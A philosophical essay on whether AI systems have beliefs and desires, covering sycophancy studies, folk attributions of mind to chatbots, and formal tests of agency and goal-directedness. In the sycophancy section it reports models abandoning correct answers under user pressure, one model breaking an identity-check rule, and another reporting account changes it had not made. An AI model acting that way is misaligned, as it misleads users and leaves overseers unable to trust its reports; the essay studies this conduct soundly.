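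Much of what looks like spinelessness therefore seems to be ignorance. A person who can't solve a puzzle may also defer, sometimes reasonably, to someone who keeps insisting on an answer. Fallacies and emotional appeals worked no better than repetition, which succeeded 15.0% of the time. But on questions with a right answer, the user was always wrong. A model that never changed its mind would have had a perfect score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have listened to a good reason.

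On personal choices, by contrast, the models endorsed what the user favoured in 77.0% of conversations. That needn't be a mistake, since the choice is often up to the user. But Pettit and Smith think norms apply to what people want as well as to what they believe, and a conversational partner who backs nearly every choice you argue for isn't much help in deciding whether it is a good one.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on both right and wrong answers, using only questions that a model answered the same way every time. They then separated two things that a simple count of concessions combines: how well a model tells right challenges from wrong ones, and how readily it concedes in general.

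Let H be how often it concedes when the user is right, and F how often it concedes when the user is wrong. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and reluctance to concede is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Three imaginary models show why both numbers matter:

| Imaginary model | Concedes when the user is right | Concedes when the user is wrong | d′ | c |
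|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way easily | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Rarely gives way | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Gives way mostly when it should | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The model that rarely gives way is no better at distinguishing a correction from a mistake than the model that gives way easily. But it would look as good as the model that gives way mostly when it should if we counted only how often each one abandons a correct answer.

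Of the seven models that Basta and colleagues tested, only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. When the user cited a source the model could not consult, five models conceded more readily and four discriminated less well. Stronger wording made little difference. Telling the models to change an answer only on evidence they could check mostly changed how readily they conceded, and it improved discrimination in only one.

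Even good discrimination here doesn't show that a model recognised a reason. The questions it got wrong were different from those it got right, and its confidence may have been lower on the ones it got wrong. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not direct evidence that a model recognises a valid correction. Their users also mostly made assertions without giving reasons.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a paper from August 2026, comes closer to what Pettit and Smith have in mind. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer, beginning with "I think the answer is", and asks whether the model is sure. In another, the model receives a note containing real evidence. In a third, the user offers the same evidence as their own opinion. A good partner in argument should ignore the first and respond to the other two. Tests on four small models suggest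 that training a model not to give in can also make it worse at learning from evidence.

According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the text they are given, and giving in to a user may be one case of this. When a prompt contained both the user's opinion and a conflicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models sided with the source more often, so they don't simply try to please the user. But preferring a source because it looks reliable is different from following an argument. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that in moral discussions, eight models gave way depending on how far a view was from their own, how credible its source seemed and who else supported it. The paper recommends that models respond to the strength of the reasons instead.

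The right response isn't always clear. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers pressed leading models on claims that the models had at first rejected in terms like "absolutely incorrect". Every model eventually accepted such a claim or suspended judgement. Newer models were better at resisting appeals to their relationship with the user, but they yielded to philosophical arguments that, because of their training, they had no independent standing to judge. The researchers count suspending judgement as a failure to keep a commitment. Pettit and Smith would presumably ask first whether the argument was good, because a person who hears a good reason to doubt her own reliability should become less confident.

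Basta and colleagues also had their seven models act as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke it mainly when customers claimed authority, and Ministral 8B reported changes that it had not made. If a human clerk made such a false report, her manager could tell her that she could have told the truth, and expect this to affect what she did next week. Telling Ministral 8B the same thing won't affect its next conversation unless someone stores the words or retrains the model, so it would do more good to complain to the company that put the model in charge of accounts.

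## Do people mean it when they say a machine wants something?

Jackson and Pettit think that the people who use the word "belief" determine what it means. If so, what people say about machines is evidence about what beliefs and desires are. If nearly everyone who sees a robot fetch a bottle says that it wanted to reach the fridge, then wanting probably doesn't require a brain. But this follows only if they mean it, and people say such things very readily.

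In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a house. They asked the first group only to "write down what happened", according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. Viewers saw a pursuit, a conflict, fear and an escape. In the 1944 figures given by UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75% described the circle in terms such as "frightened" and "timid".

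The percentages are hard to interpret because some of the questions, reproduced on the website *heider and simmel*, assume that the shapes are people. A student asked "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" could answer "a bully" just to go along with the question. The free descriptions are better evidence that this way of talking comes naturally. Even so, the students probably didn't think that a triangle wanted anything, since it would have followed the same path at every showing, whatever anyone put in its way.

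*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spatola and colleagues in which participants saw examples of people interacting with robots. They rated how plausible they found mental, human or spiritual interpretations of each scene. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects or places have a spirit, were more willing to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to attribute emotion, but not thought. These differences must come from the viewers rather than the robots' behavior.

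People can also rate an interpretation as plausible without accepting it. An experimenter could instead make them choose between "it wanted the bottle" and "its arm followed a programmed path", but someone might choose the first only because it better helps them predict what the robot will do next.

### What people say about chatbots

Surveys about chatbots often ask whether they are conscious, which is a different question from whether they have beliefs and desires. You can think a chatbot knows which shops sell beer without thinking it feels anything. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) traces a similar distinction back to a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues about the minds of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied mainly on agency, or how far people thought something could make plans and carry them out, and experience, or how far they thought it could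 feel things.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate ChatGPT on twenty mental states in the summer of 2024 for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. On a scale from 1 to 100, the ten states related to intelligence, such as knowing, choosing and planning, averaged 59.39. The ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12.25. On a separate question about consciousness, 43% gave the lowest rating and the average was 21.51.

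Neither belief nor desire was on the list. Knowing something normally involves believing it, and planning suggests having a goal. But hope, which seems to involve a desire, was among the experiences, so we can't tell from these averages whether people think ChatGPT wants things.

A September 2025 poll comes closer to an answer. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% of Americans said their main AI assistant probably or definitely doesn't have intentions, 37% said it probably or definitely does, and 16% weren't sure. Only 353 of the survey's 1,519 respondents answered this question, and the margin of error was 6.8 points, so the lead for "no" could be due to chance.

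The largest recent survey was about consciousness. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, reports that about a third of its more than 3,000 participants, from seventy countries, had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. That third would include people who believed it only briefly.

### Belief, shorthand and make-believe

When a man says of his phone, "It wants me to rate the app again," he might literally believe that the phone has a desire. He might be using shorthand, and be just as willing to say that the app shows the same request every time he opens it. Or he might be pretending that the phone is a nagging child.

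Shevlin calls an attribution unironic if the speaker would stand by it on reflection, and ironic if it is only playful or a convenient way of thinking. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that the same sentence can express. In some of them, the speaker doesn't care whether the sentence is true. For example, a person may give the survey answer he thinks is expected, or praise a chatbot out of loyalty to an online forum. Replika's maker markets the companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" but says on another page that it is not sentient.

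*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) gives the fullest defence of the make-believe reading. It uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is a real object whose features determine what the players should imagine. If children agree that the carpet is lava, a child who steps on it has, in the game, stepped in lava. Likewise, when a chatbot's program displays "How does that make you feel?", we should imagine that someone has asked a question. The text is a prop, and the chatbot is a fictional character in the game.

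Mallory applies this to a story about Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of "powerful delusional thinking", but Mallory doubts it. If she had thought she was talking to an artificial person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted privacy because she was typing about personal matters.

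So she probably didn't take the program for a person. But she might have believed something more modest, such as that it understood her or wanted to hear more about her family. Such a belief can be quite ordinary, like thinking that a cat wants breakfast.

Mallory's general argument has a similar gap. He says that users either believe they are engaging with agents, which would be delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, or make believe that they are. He accepts that some users are deluded. But he leaves out the possibility that users are speaking in shorthand, and the possibility that some of what they believe is true. He overlooks the second partly because he starts from theories of meaning on which current chatbots have no intentions to communicate.

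Shevlin has two objections to treating chatbots only as characters. First, people will find the pretence hard to keep up, because companies often design chatbots to make users forget it. Second, fiction normally has a real mind behind it. If an actor's character shouts, we can explain this by the actor's intention to portray an angry man. If nobody is behind the chatbot's character, we need another explanation for its consistent behaviour. Mallory would say that the language model and its training data take the place of an author, much as a calculator produces correct sums without knowing arithmetic. Whether this explanation is enough depends on what the models do, not on what their users are thinking.

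### How to tell the difference

To tell whether someone means a claim, Peters suggests checking whether she uses it in reasoning and planning, and how she responds to evidence against it. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. He sought legal representation for it and lost his job. As Shevlin points out, people don't take such risks for a game. Someone who believes a claim also responds to contrary evidence by changing her mind or arguing, while someone pretending that the carpet is lava doesn't mind being told it isn't.

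Feelings are a poorer guide to what people believe. Peters thinks that guilt about insulting a chatbot might point to an unconscious attitude that it can suffer, even in someone who sincerely denies that it can. But people also feel guilty about abandoning a childhood teddy bear, and the theatregoer cries real tears over characters she knows are fictional.

Colombatto and her colleagues looked at people's decisions as well as their ratings. Participants answered forty questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer they saw a choice they believed was ChatGPT's, though it really came from earlier participants, and could change their own. People who had rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who had rated its capacity for experience more highly took it slightly less often. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended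 to say they trusted it more in general, but they were not more likely to take the advice.

What people say about ChatGPT's knowledge therefore seems connected to what they do. That doesn't show that they mean it literally, since people also rely on calculators. Mallory describes "asking" a calculator for a sum as a game of make-believe from which we learn something true.

Literal belief and shorthand are the hardest to tell apart. Someone who believes that the robot wants the bottle and someone who says so as shorthand will both expect it to try the balcony next. They may differ only in how they answer the question "Does it *really* want the bottle?" According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge don't have them.

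We could conclude that these users were speaking loosely. Dennett could reply that a system has beliefs if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough, even if its users tell a psychologist that it has none. If Curry is right that people may not think of beliefs as inner causes, the users needn't have been claiming anything about the system's insides. The finding is a bigger problem for Jackson and Pettit, because on their view everyday practice fixes what "belief" means, and that practice includes both the ascription and the denial.

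### When does a common opinion count?

Some philosophers think we should take these ascriptions seriously even if many of them turn out to be wrong. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and colleagues, 2025) argues that if you had written to a pen pal all your life, you wouldn't need to see her to conclude that she had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to abandon that conclusion just because she turned out to be a machine. The paper concludes that ascribing mental states to something that seems to have them is a reasonable default, which further evidence can overturn.

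They limit this to states that plausibly require little of a system, such as belief and desire, and are much more cautious about consciousness. Shevlin makes a similar division between "shallow" and "deep" states. Some people report having no mental imagery but can still solve puzzles about rotating objects. We say they do it without imagery, not that they have imagery of another kind, so "imagery" is partly a word for *how* someone does something. Shevlin thinks this is much less true of "belief". But Block's look-up machine suggests that belief isn't completely shallow, because many people would stop saying the machine believed anything once they learned how it worked.

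Grzankowski and colleagues compare "belief" with "plant". Biologists can tell from ordinary use of the word roughly which group of organisms to look for, though they may then decide that kelp isn't a plant. Similarly, if people readily apply "belief" to chatbots, theorists of belief should try to cover chatbots, and anyone who denies that chatbots have beliefs should explain why so many people are wrong.

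This argument works only if people are speaking literally. Grzankowski and colleagues say we should assume they are unless someone has a more plausible account of what they mean. People might instead be engaging in make-believe or using shorthand, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence against those two explanations.

Even when people use a word literally, their usage can mislead us about what the word covers. If everyone on the shore calls a wooden decoy a duck, that shows only that it looks like a duck from the shore. If they picked it up and still called it a duck, we might wonder whether "duck" covers wooden ones. So what people say about chatbots after learning how they work and using them for a while is better evidence than their first impressions.

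Critics reply that people see minds in anything that talks. They call this anthropomorphism, the projection of human qualities onto things that lack them. Freire and colleagues cite the psychologist Justin Barrett, who thinks that evolution made us too quick to detect agents because missing a predator may be fatal, while a false alarm over a bush in the wind does little harm. Freire and colleagues call the corresponding tendency with language "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. Even in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", ChatGPT has the grammatical role of an agent.

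Even if people ascribe wants too readily, their ascriptions can still be evidence. Suppose people ascribe wants to 95% of the things that have them. If they also ascribe wants to 5% of the things that don't, each ascription multiplies the odds that the thing wants something by 95/5, or 19. If they do so for 60% of the things that don't, it multiplies the odds by only 95/60, or about 1.6. Starting from even odds, an ascription would make us 95% confident in the first case and 61% in the second.

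Nobody has measured how accurately people attribute wants, and we couldn't without already knowing which things have them. But people do seem to distinguish between machines. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people generally see more agency in language models than in Amazon's Alexa, and less than in more autonomous systems. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that ELIZA soon stops seeming like an agent in conversation, but a language model doesn't. Freire and colleagues answer that language models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a better chatbot might just produce a stronger illusion.

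To tell an illusion from a good judgement, we need to know what people are responding to. Suppose a company gave its assistant a warmer voice but left its behaviour otherwise unchanged, and twice as many users then said that it wanted to help them. The extra ascriptions would be no evidence that it did. They would be better evidence if users had seen the assistant find one shop shut and look for another, as a system with a goal would. By the same test, seeing goals in Heider and Simmel's triangles is an illusion, because the triangles wouldn't have gone round an obstacle.

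According to Grzankowski and colleagues, to explain away the ascription of a mental state, a rival explanation must be incompatible with the mental one and better than it. The objection that a machine is "only multiplying matrices" fails the first condition, since people can have beliefs even though their neurons are only exchanging signals. Training on human text is a more serious rival explanation when a chatbot says it is happy, because the chatbot would probably have learned to say so whether or not it was happy.

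The same should apply to "I want to help you". A chatbot's statements about its own desires are therefore weak evidence that it has them, even if a system needs little to have desires. In an experiment that Shevlin describes, Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending business, and the copy told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

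Another way to explain away an ascription is to show that the ability behind it doesn't extend to new cases. A student who passes only her own tutor's arithmetic tests has probably memorised the answers. But a single strange failure doesn't necessarily show that an ability is this limited. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to the way models receive text, in chunks instead of single letters. This problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

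Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a chatbot might have only a leaner kind of belief than ours. This "F-belief", named after Fodor, is an internal state that has content and plays the usual causal role of a belief, perhaps without the self-awareness or emotion that human beliefs can involve. Allowing this makes their conclusion easier to defend but weakens the appeal to what people say. Someone who says that a chatbot believes the shop is shut is using the ordinary word "believes". She may be right if ordinary belief requires no more than F-belief, but if it requires more, her statement is at best nearly true of a chatbot that has only F-beliefs.

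## How can the intentional stance be made into a test?

To use the intentional stance as a test, researchers predict what a system would do if it were pursuing a goal in light of what it has observed, and what it would do if it followed a fixed mechanism. They then check which predictions are better.

### Agents and devices

Dennett left the comparison informal, but Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn it into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by listing what output it gives for each input, and as an agent by specifying what it is trying to achieve. They then apply Bayes' rule:

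P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before anyone has watched the system, and they set it at 1. The second is the probability of the system's later behavior under one description divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose someone places a fridge at random on a robot's left or right, and the robot reaches it in 9 of 10 trials. If the robot is an agent that wants to reach the fridge and goes the wrong way 10% of the time, the probability of this exact sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387. If it is a device that turns left or right at random with equal probability, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The ratio is about 40, so someone who started with even odds should now be about 98% confident that the robot is the agent rather than the random device.

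This favors the agent hypothesis too much, because we chose the error rate after seeing the results. Orseau and colleagues instead average over every error rate from 0 to 1. Here that gives a probability of 1/110, and the ratio drops to about 9.

The coin-tosser is also a weak alternative to the agent hypothesis. Suppose the fridge has a light on its door, and the robot is a device that turns towards the light, with the same 10% error rate. This hypothesis makes the ten trials as probable as the agent hypothesis does, so the ratio between them is 1, and more trials of the same kind won't change it. To tell the two apart, we have to move the light to the other side. If the robot still reaches the fridge in 9 of the next 10 trials, the agent hypothesis makes this result 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as probable as the light-following hypothesis does. If it goes to the light 9 times instead,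 the light-following hypothesis is favoured by the same factor.

Even then, the robot might be following the fridge's hum. We could muffle the hum and try again, but some device description will always fit. For example, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is a fixed network, and we could describe it by listing its connection weights. Saying that it wants to win at Go is much shorter. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest giving longer descriptions a lower starting probability, halving it for each extra bit. A thermostat is a borderline case because its description as a device and its description in terms of goals are about equally short.

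This doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. A program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do is itself a mechanism, so adding it to an agent description gives a device description that is longer only by a fixed amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues propose reducing this problem by also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

A simpler version of the method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, while each possible device chose its next move based on its previous move and the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it could have done so in 36. When it ran in circles or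 followed the walls, it counted as a device.

These verdicts depend on which goals and mechanisms the researchers include. A triangle that ran in circles to guard something would have counted as a device, because guarding wasn't among the four goals. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, though neither description predicted its movement well. Orseau and colleagues say the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

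### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects. They argue that a test which considers only what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Orseau and colleagues could answer that "it stays where it is" is a simpler description of the rock. But Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes it more directly, because the rock would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

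In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that sets off to the right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that sets off to the left only 30%. If we make the ice so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should learn to set off to the left. If it does, it is adapting to what its actions now achieve.

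The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it will keep turning the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone has rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished network generally doesn't, because its connections no longer change.

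But a frozen network could still pass if it kept track of what had just happened. Suppose we swap the fridge robot's motors, so that its command to turn left turns it right. A robot that misses the fridge once and then reverses its commands has adapted, even if its network hasn't changed.

The mouse also has to know that the ice has changed, since otherwise its failure to adapt shows nothing. This seems to require us to ascribe a belief before we can run the test. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by giving the mouse repeated trials under the new conditions, so it can learn. That works well for a mouse, but it is less clear how many trials a robot should get.

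### Putting a number on it

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead. For a given goal, they consider agents at every level of competence, and assume as little else about them as possible. They then find the level that best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guesses. If a system has two options and chooses the better one with probability q, the score is

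q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) − ln ½.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The fridge robot, at 90%, scores 0.37. Over ten trials its score adds up to 3.68, the natural logarithm of the ratio of about 40 that we found for the agent against the coin-tosser. The score therefore measures the evidence for a goal over random behaviour. It doesn't compare the goal with other mechanisms, so a robot that follows the light also scores 0.37, as long as the light stays on the fridge.

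A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its success in avoiding the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make such scores negative. Success at an easy task rightly counts for less. In a kitchen lined with fridges, for example, a robot would reach one whichever way it turned. In one of their experiments, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square long and 16.8 when it was three squares long.

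The choice of goal matters even more. Any system that doesn't act at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so measuring whether a chatbot aims to produce the text it produces would be pointless. We have to pick an effect of the text, such as whether the user buys something. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if we pick the wrong one, a system with a strong goal may get a low score.

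*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept the point about fit without accepting the conclusion. The observer chooses which goals to try, but how well each one predicts the behaviour doesn't depend on the observer.

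Another scoring scheme relies more on how lawyers think about intention. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari drew on American case law and philosophy to identify five features of intentional behaviour: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. A system scores 0 for purpose if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate its goal but is easily diverted from it, and 2 if it keeps to the goal within a single context. A robot that could say it was fetching a beer, but gave up when a bystander mentioned the laundry, would score 1.

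### Did it want the beer?

These tests can give good evidence that a system is pursuing something, but we can't work out both what it wants and what it believes from its behaviour alone. If the robot turns left, the turn would make sense if it wanted to reach the fridge and believed the fridge was on the left, but also if it wanted to avoid the fridge and believed the fridge was on the right.

More trials help only if we make some assumption. If the fridge is in plain view and the robot reaches it nearly every time, the second explanation requires the robot to be wrong about where the fridge is in nearly every trial. Most of us would reject that as absurd, but we would then be assuming that the robot is usually right about such things, as Dennett assumes about people.

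McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show what can happen without such assumptions. They ascribe to a system a goal and a picture of the world it is in, and they allow any ascription that makes the system's behaviour the best way to reach the goal in that world. They prove that if a system doesn't act at random, there is always an ascription on which its behaviour is the only best one. We can say that it believes it will fail for ever unless it does exactly what it does. (The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).)

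This works the same way as ascribing to Dennett's lectern a wish to stay where it is, so we can't identify agents by asking which systems behave ideally for some goal. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which ascriptions are better.

They also find that beliefs and goals are hard to separate even in an ideal agent. Suppose a robot's only aim is to deliver at least one beer. It is 90% sure that it has just delivered one, but it can't check. It should act as if the delivery had failed, because if it succeeded, nothing the robot does next will matter. Someone watching it set off again might wrongly conclude that it believed the delivery had failed.

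### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work if the agent may be irrational. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people value by watching them.

They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives the value it places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. If π is what the agent would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. An observer may know π perfectly but can't see p or R, and for any R whatever, there is some planner that produces π. So the observer looks for the simplest pair, and these are among the candidates:

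1. The robot values nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour whatever it values.
2. The robot values doing exactly what it does in each situation, and always takes the action it values most at that moment.
3. The robot wants to stay away from the beer, and reliably does what is worst for getting what it wants.

The first two are hardly more complicated than a bare description of the behaviour. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. The third takes the sensible account, in which the robot wants the beer and plans well, and reverses both the values and the planner. This adds little more than two minus signs, so the third is about as simple as the sensible account.

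Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal. They measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, which depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer had the shortest program, but they think the results hold for any reasonable language.

More experiments like those above wouldn't rule out a robot that reliably does the worst thing for its goals, because it too would follow the fridge when we moved it and adapt if we swapped its motors. Kenton and colleagues rule it out by assuming that agents choose what is best for their goals.

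We could also appeal to what "want" means. On Michael Smith's account, wanting to stay away from the beer disposes you to stay away from it, so a robot that always goes to the beer doesn't want to stay away. This is a good reason to reject the third pair, but it comes from our concept of desire, not from watching the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that go beyond the observed behavior "normative assumptions". They think people must share some of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

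The meaning of "want" doesn't settle less extreme cases. Suppose a man on a diet goes to the fridge every night and eats cake. He may want the cake more than he wants to lose weight, or he may want to lose weight more and keep giving in. A robot built to help him would have to decide whether to bring him the cake or hide it.

### Karl and the robot

David Lewis looked for the assumptions we need long before anyone tried to program them. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each of his particles, and must work out what he believes and wants. These facts include Karl's history and how one thing about him depends on another, so we know far more than someone who only watches him.

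Lewis still thinks we need principles to get from these facts to Karl's mind. One, the principle of rationalisation, requires us to choose beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational. Another, the principle of charity, requires us to ascribe to him the beliefs and desires we would have if we had his life and evidence.

Suppose Karl opens a fridge, sees a beer and takes it. In his place we would believe there was a beer in front of us, so by the principle of charity we attribute that belief to him. The principle of rationalisation then implies that he probably wants the beer. An account on which he hates beer and always does what is worst for his aims violates the principle of rationalisation. An account on which he values each of his movements for its own sake violates the principle of charity, because we wouldn't value them that way.

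Lewis was less willing than Dennett to accept that two interpretations might do equally well. He said that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions for Karl, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

Charity is harder to apply to the household robot. In its place we might want to drink the beer or sit down, but the robot doesn't get thirsty or tired. Comparing it with others of its kind may help. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated his problem too individualistically, and that his question would have been right if Karl were a unique being. But it isn't obvious whether the robot's kind is everything with the same body, the same software, or the same training.

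Charity about beliefs is easier to justify. If the robot's camera is pointing at the fridge and the robot steers round a chair to reach it, we can reasonably suppose that the robot has registered where both are. We can then use rationalisation to work out what it wants, without having to imagine wanting it ourselves.

The robot may still be wrong about where the fridge is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) allows for this by judging an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the truth. A robot that goes to the wrong side of the room because it misjudged the fridge's position could then count as trying to reach the fridge. But researchers would first have to find the internal state that represents the fridge's position, and the obvious way is to look for one that usually changes when the fridge moves. This again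 assumes that the robot is usually right.

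## Do language models behave as if they had beliefs?

We can't tell what a robot believes from its behaviour without assuming something about what it wants. With a language model, an experimenter can avoid part of this problem by telling the model what to aim for. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, for example, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a model a patient's details and asked whether to screen her for kidney disease, given that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test. If the model follows the instruction, its answer should depend only on the probability it assigns to the disease.

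### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder hypothesize that a model acts as if it had a single degree of belief about each case, a hidden number z between 0 and 1. If so, someone who works out z from some of the model's answers can predict its answers to other questions about the same case. If the model just reacts to the wording of each question, no single number will allow such predictions.

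The number also has to predict the answers in a simple way. With enough decimal places, one number could encode any set of answers whatever, so it would explain nothing if each question could use z in its own complicated way. Smolin and Wilder therefore assume that for every yes-or-no question

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z).

Here a = 1 means that the model outputs yes, and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes when the model's degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)]. The log odds of a yes therefore rise in a straight line with the log odds of the belief. Each question has its own α and β. Since β is always positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill makes a yes more likely. A large β makes the model switch sharply from no to yes, and α helps to set the point where it switches.

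Suppose the instruction is to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20%, and the model switches at exactly that point. The formula then gives these chances of a yes:

| Degree of belief (z) | Chance of a yes if β = 4 | Chance of a yes if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 63% |

When a question asks for a probability, they assume that the model's answers scatter around z itself.

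They tested nine models in three domains. The first was kidney disease screening, with data from an American health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. A model read the transcript of a game and decided, for example, whether to vote out a player named Jamie. In the third, a model read about a social science experiment and forecast which of two conditions would have the higher average result.

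For each of 500 cases in each domain, a model gave 16 outputs. Three were estimates of how likely something was, given as a number, a range or a rating. The other 13 were decisions, and 12 of these came in matched sets of three. For example, someone who wants the best result on average would make the same choice whether told to screen a patient if the probability of illness is at least 20%, told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or told that screening wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if she isn't.

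Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases, then used it on new cases to predict the decisions from the estimates and the estimates from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of differing answers in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

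They also tested the formula on kinds of question it had not been fitted to. They fitted it on two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the answers almost perfectly, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made the equivalent choice worded differently. People do this too, and it may just be caution about betting. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

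Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. For example, a medical risk calculator that computed a probability from a patient's age and weight, then applied whatever threshold it was given, would pass the kidney test perfectly, but few people would say it believed the patient was ill. The calculator couldn't play Werewolf, though, whereas capable models did well in all three domains. But the experiment tests one yes-or-no matter at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model's belief about one thing leads it to other beliefs or guides it through a long task.

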